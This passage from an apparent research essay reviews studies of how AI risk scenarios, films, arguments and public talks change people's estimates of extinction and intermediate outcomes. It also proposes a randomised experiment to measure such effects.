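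If many readers scale stories down like this, an extreme scenario could raise the probability they give to bad intermediate outcomes. The usual worry is nearly the opposite, that such scenarios make people overlook intermediate outcomes. A few students reacted against the films and became more positive about AI because they found the stories so one-sided.

These interviews can't show how common each reaction is. The students were young, educated and from one city, and they were recalling years of films rather than responding to a particular story. They weren't randomly assigned to watch films such as *Terminator*, so it is also unclear whether films caused their views. The later group relied more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT, which suggests that the influence of fiction weakens as people use AI themselves.

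### Arguments and talks

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, members of the American public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again. The organisers polled about 570 people over four rounds and describe the poll as small and scrappy.

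In the main round, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Several details suggest that much of this movement was noise:

- One "argument" claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven.
- People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't find their first answer again.
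- People who chose from ranges gave much lower estimates to begin with, perhaps because two of the buttons offered figures below 5 percent.

In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, often after calling the argument fairly compelling, and 7 raised them. When the organisers removed the counterarguments they had listed under each argument, the average change became positive. The counterarguments therefore seem to have affected people's estimates more than the arguments did.

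Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control raised estimates the most, ahead of arguments about AI as a rival species. An appeal to expert opinion ranked last. It included experts' estimate of around 5 percent for the probability of extinction, and a commenter suggested that people had moved their own, higher estimates towards that number. With only about 45 people per argument, the exact ranking is not very reliable.

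A live audience's estimates moved further. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote, and then discussed it with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised common objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from about 51 to 57 percent.

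| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates moved more. The newcomers may have learned more because the arguments were new to them, or a vivid case could be less persuasive to people who have heard it before. The survey can't separate these explanations. People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

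The study had no comparison group, and people who have just heard a speaker argue for an hour may give the answers he seems to want. The speaker was also a co-author of the study. His audience was unusual, since its median estimate before the talk was in the range of 40 to 60 percent, compared with 5 percent for AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023. The result shows that one evening can change what interested people report that same evening. By contrast, the opposing groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' project changed their estimates little after eight weeks of argument.

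The Harvard survey had no question about how likely the audience thought utopia was, so it gives only an upper limit for intermediate outcomes. That limit fell from about 49 to 43 percent.

### Do stories about extinction distract from other harms?

Many people have claimed that stories about existential risk from AI distract from its immediate harms. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might draw attention away from more pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

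Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about existential risk, another's about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group read none. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing how readers respond to extreme futures and to ordinary problems, although a headline is much less absorbing than a story.

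Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people who had read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not appear in the third and largest experiment. Whatever they read, people rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

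This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, at least for headlines and for the few minutes after reading them. It is weaker evidence about probabilities, since people could raise their ratings of both kinds of risk at once. The experiments also did not measure how newspapers divide their space or how legislatures divide their time, where giving more to one subject leaves less for another.

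### Policies, dates and fatalism

A scenario might affect what people want done even if it hardly changes how likely they think an outcome is. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this by varying the date in a prediction about AI. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to one of three short texts. Each text described experts predicting that AI could replace workers from software engineers to nurses, by 2026 in one text, 2030 in another and 2060 in the third.

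Together, the three texts made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment caused by technology, but earlier dates did not generally raise concern more than later ones. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable. None of the texts increased support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. If this carries over to longer stories, setting a scenario in 2027 instead of 2040 may attract attention without increasing readers' support for any particular policy.

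People may respond more strongly when the decision is their own. In an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain, those who watched a video about AI displacing workers became much less inclined to adopt AI in their own organisations, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. A video about productivity gains had no significant effect on average.

In a pilot experiment with 42 people from an online community, half read a crisis scenario in which they were the US president and learned that China was about to hand control of its military to a rapidly improving AI. In the scenario, their advisers recommended an immediate strike, and 38 percent of these participants authorised it. All participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of US–China cooperation over the next hundred years. Those who had read the scenario gave higher estimates for all four. For example, they put the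 chance of a joint pause in AI development at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the control group.

Imagining a near-disaster may therefore make people think governments will act to avoid one, which would shift probability towards intermediate outcomes. But the sample was very small, and the combined result was only just significant (p = 0.04). The questions were all about cooperation, so we don't know whether war would also have seemed more likely.

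None of these experiments asked readers an open-ended question about which policies came to mind. It seems plausible, but is still a guess, that *AI 2027*, whose outcome depends on a decision to slow down or carry on, makes people think about a pause, and that Citrini Research's scenario makes them think about taxes and unemployment benefits.

The evidence on fatalism is thinner and comes mostly from research on climate change. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read messages written as if from the future. Compared with a control group, they felt worse about a future without climate action and better about one with it, but thought the good future less likely. A warning could therefore make people care more and hope less. The Harvard audience showed no sign of giving up. Agreement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority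 rose from 93 to 96 percent, though people can agree with a statement without acting on it.

Another worry is that people will dismiss the whole subject if a scenario's events don't happen by the date it gives. Wilson writes on the Effective Altruism Forum that friends and relatives often answer warnings about AI by saying that earlier alarms about technology came to nothing. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may also dismiss real dangers because they resemble film plots. Both reactions are plausible, but no study has followed readers past the date in a scenario. A missed date might do little damage to the subject's credibility if other parts of the scenario had come true by then.

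### Officials, investors and the press

Reactions to *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* are the best documented. Citrini Research published it on Sunday 22 February 2026. The next day the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points, and only 27 percent of stocks rose. The market commentator James DePorre (2026) called the scenario the primary reason for the fall. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

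The cause of the fall in prices has to be inferred. DePorre also described a market already nervous about AI. Earlier in the month, according to Fortune (2026), an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer warning office workers about their jobs had been viewed 85 million times. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) dates other news about the abilities of AI agents to 23 and 24 February, so investors may have been reacting to several things at once. Some may have sold because they expected other people to sell, without changing their own minds about AI.

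Many readers argued with the scenario as if it were a forecast, despite the disclaimer in its preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The firm pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 percent in a year, and argued that replacing office workers would take so much computing power that its price would rise and slow the replacement. Lichtenberg describes the scenario as fiction in one paragraph but writes in another that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath".

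There is less evidence about officials. Vice President JD Vance seems to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025, *AI #117*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, cited him as proof that someone important might read an essay. People who had followed the scenario disagreed about whether it had influenced him, though they could not know what he would have said without reading it. One thought it had failed, because Vance still treated a pause in AI development mainly as a risk to the United States in a race with China. Another thought it remarkable that a vice president would consider a pause at all.

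Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes officials' later change of attitude instead to seeing what a new AI model could do. In February 2025 Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but about a year later the administration was reconsidering.

Journalists have mostly reported on the scenarios without saying how reading them affected their own views. One exception is Ross Douthat of the New York Times, who told Daniel Kokotajlo in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025) that *AI 2027* had given him about two hours of dark thoughts, after which he set it aside. This is only one person's account, though other readers may react similarly.

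### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could randomly assign people to read a scenario with an extreme ending, one with an intermediate ending, a mixed set, or no scenario. Before reading, just afterwards and some months later, each person would divide 100 percent among the five outcomes that Grace and colleagues used, which range from extremely good to extremely bad.

Asking for all five probabilities matters because very different reactions can produce the same answers in a survey about worry. The table shows two invented results for people who have read a story about extinction. The first column uses the average answers AI researchers gave in 2023 as a starting point.

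| Outcome | No scenario | If extinction displaces the rest | If readers expect a milder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance good | 29% | 26% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 19% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 16% | 27% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| Three middle answers together | 68% | 61% | 70% |

Both groups of readers have become more pessimistic, but the share for intermediate outcomes has fallen in the first group and risen in the second. Asking only about extinction would reveal the change in the first group but little of the change in the second.

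The stories would need to have the same length, vividness and facts, and differ only in how they end. Each group should have several stories, with each person reading one, because with a single pair the groups' responses might differ only because one story was better written. Half of the people in the group without a scenario could read the same facts and arguments as a plain list, and the other half something unrelated. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments that made similar comparisons, testing personalised stories about the effects of policies against both an expert's text and writing on an unrelated topic. The stories made distant risks feel closer than the expert's text did, by just under 0.4 standard deviations. Some participants rejected details they found unrealistic, so the AI experiment should also measure whether readers believed the story.

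All participants would need to answer in the same format, with fixed dates such as 2040 and 2100. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the institute in which changing the wording altered the estimated chance of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. A biased format would do less harm here than in an ordinary poll, because the bias would affect every group and largely cancel out when researchers compared them. Giving a first estimate might make people reluctant to change it, so some participants should answer only after reading.

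The experiment would be large but feasible. Suppose the intermediate share varies between people with a standard deviation of 25 points, and their first and second answers correlate at 0.7. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two groups would require about 560 people per group, or 2,240 for four groups. If a third did not return months later, the researchers would have to start with about 3,400. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 4,800 for their third experiment.

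Studies of scenario readers could usefully measure actions and forecasts as well as opinions. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) included petitions in a survey experiment about AI and jobs with 11,418 people in three countries, and scenario readers could also be asked to choose which of several petitions to sign. Readers could also forecast some events due within a year, which would show whether a scenario had made them more accurate or only changed their minds.

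Random assignment would not show how people who seek out these stories respond to them. A survey of *AI 2027* readers could, but it would need to record their probabilities before October 2027, when the main story ends. Asking the same people again in 2028 could show whether they dismiss the whole subject if the events in the story have not happened.
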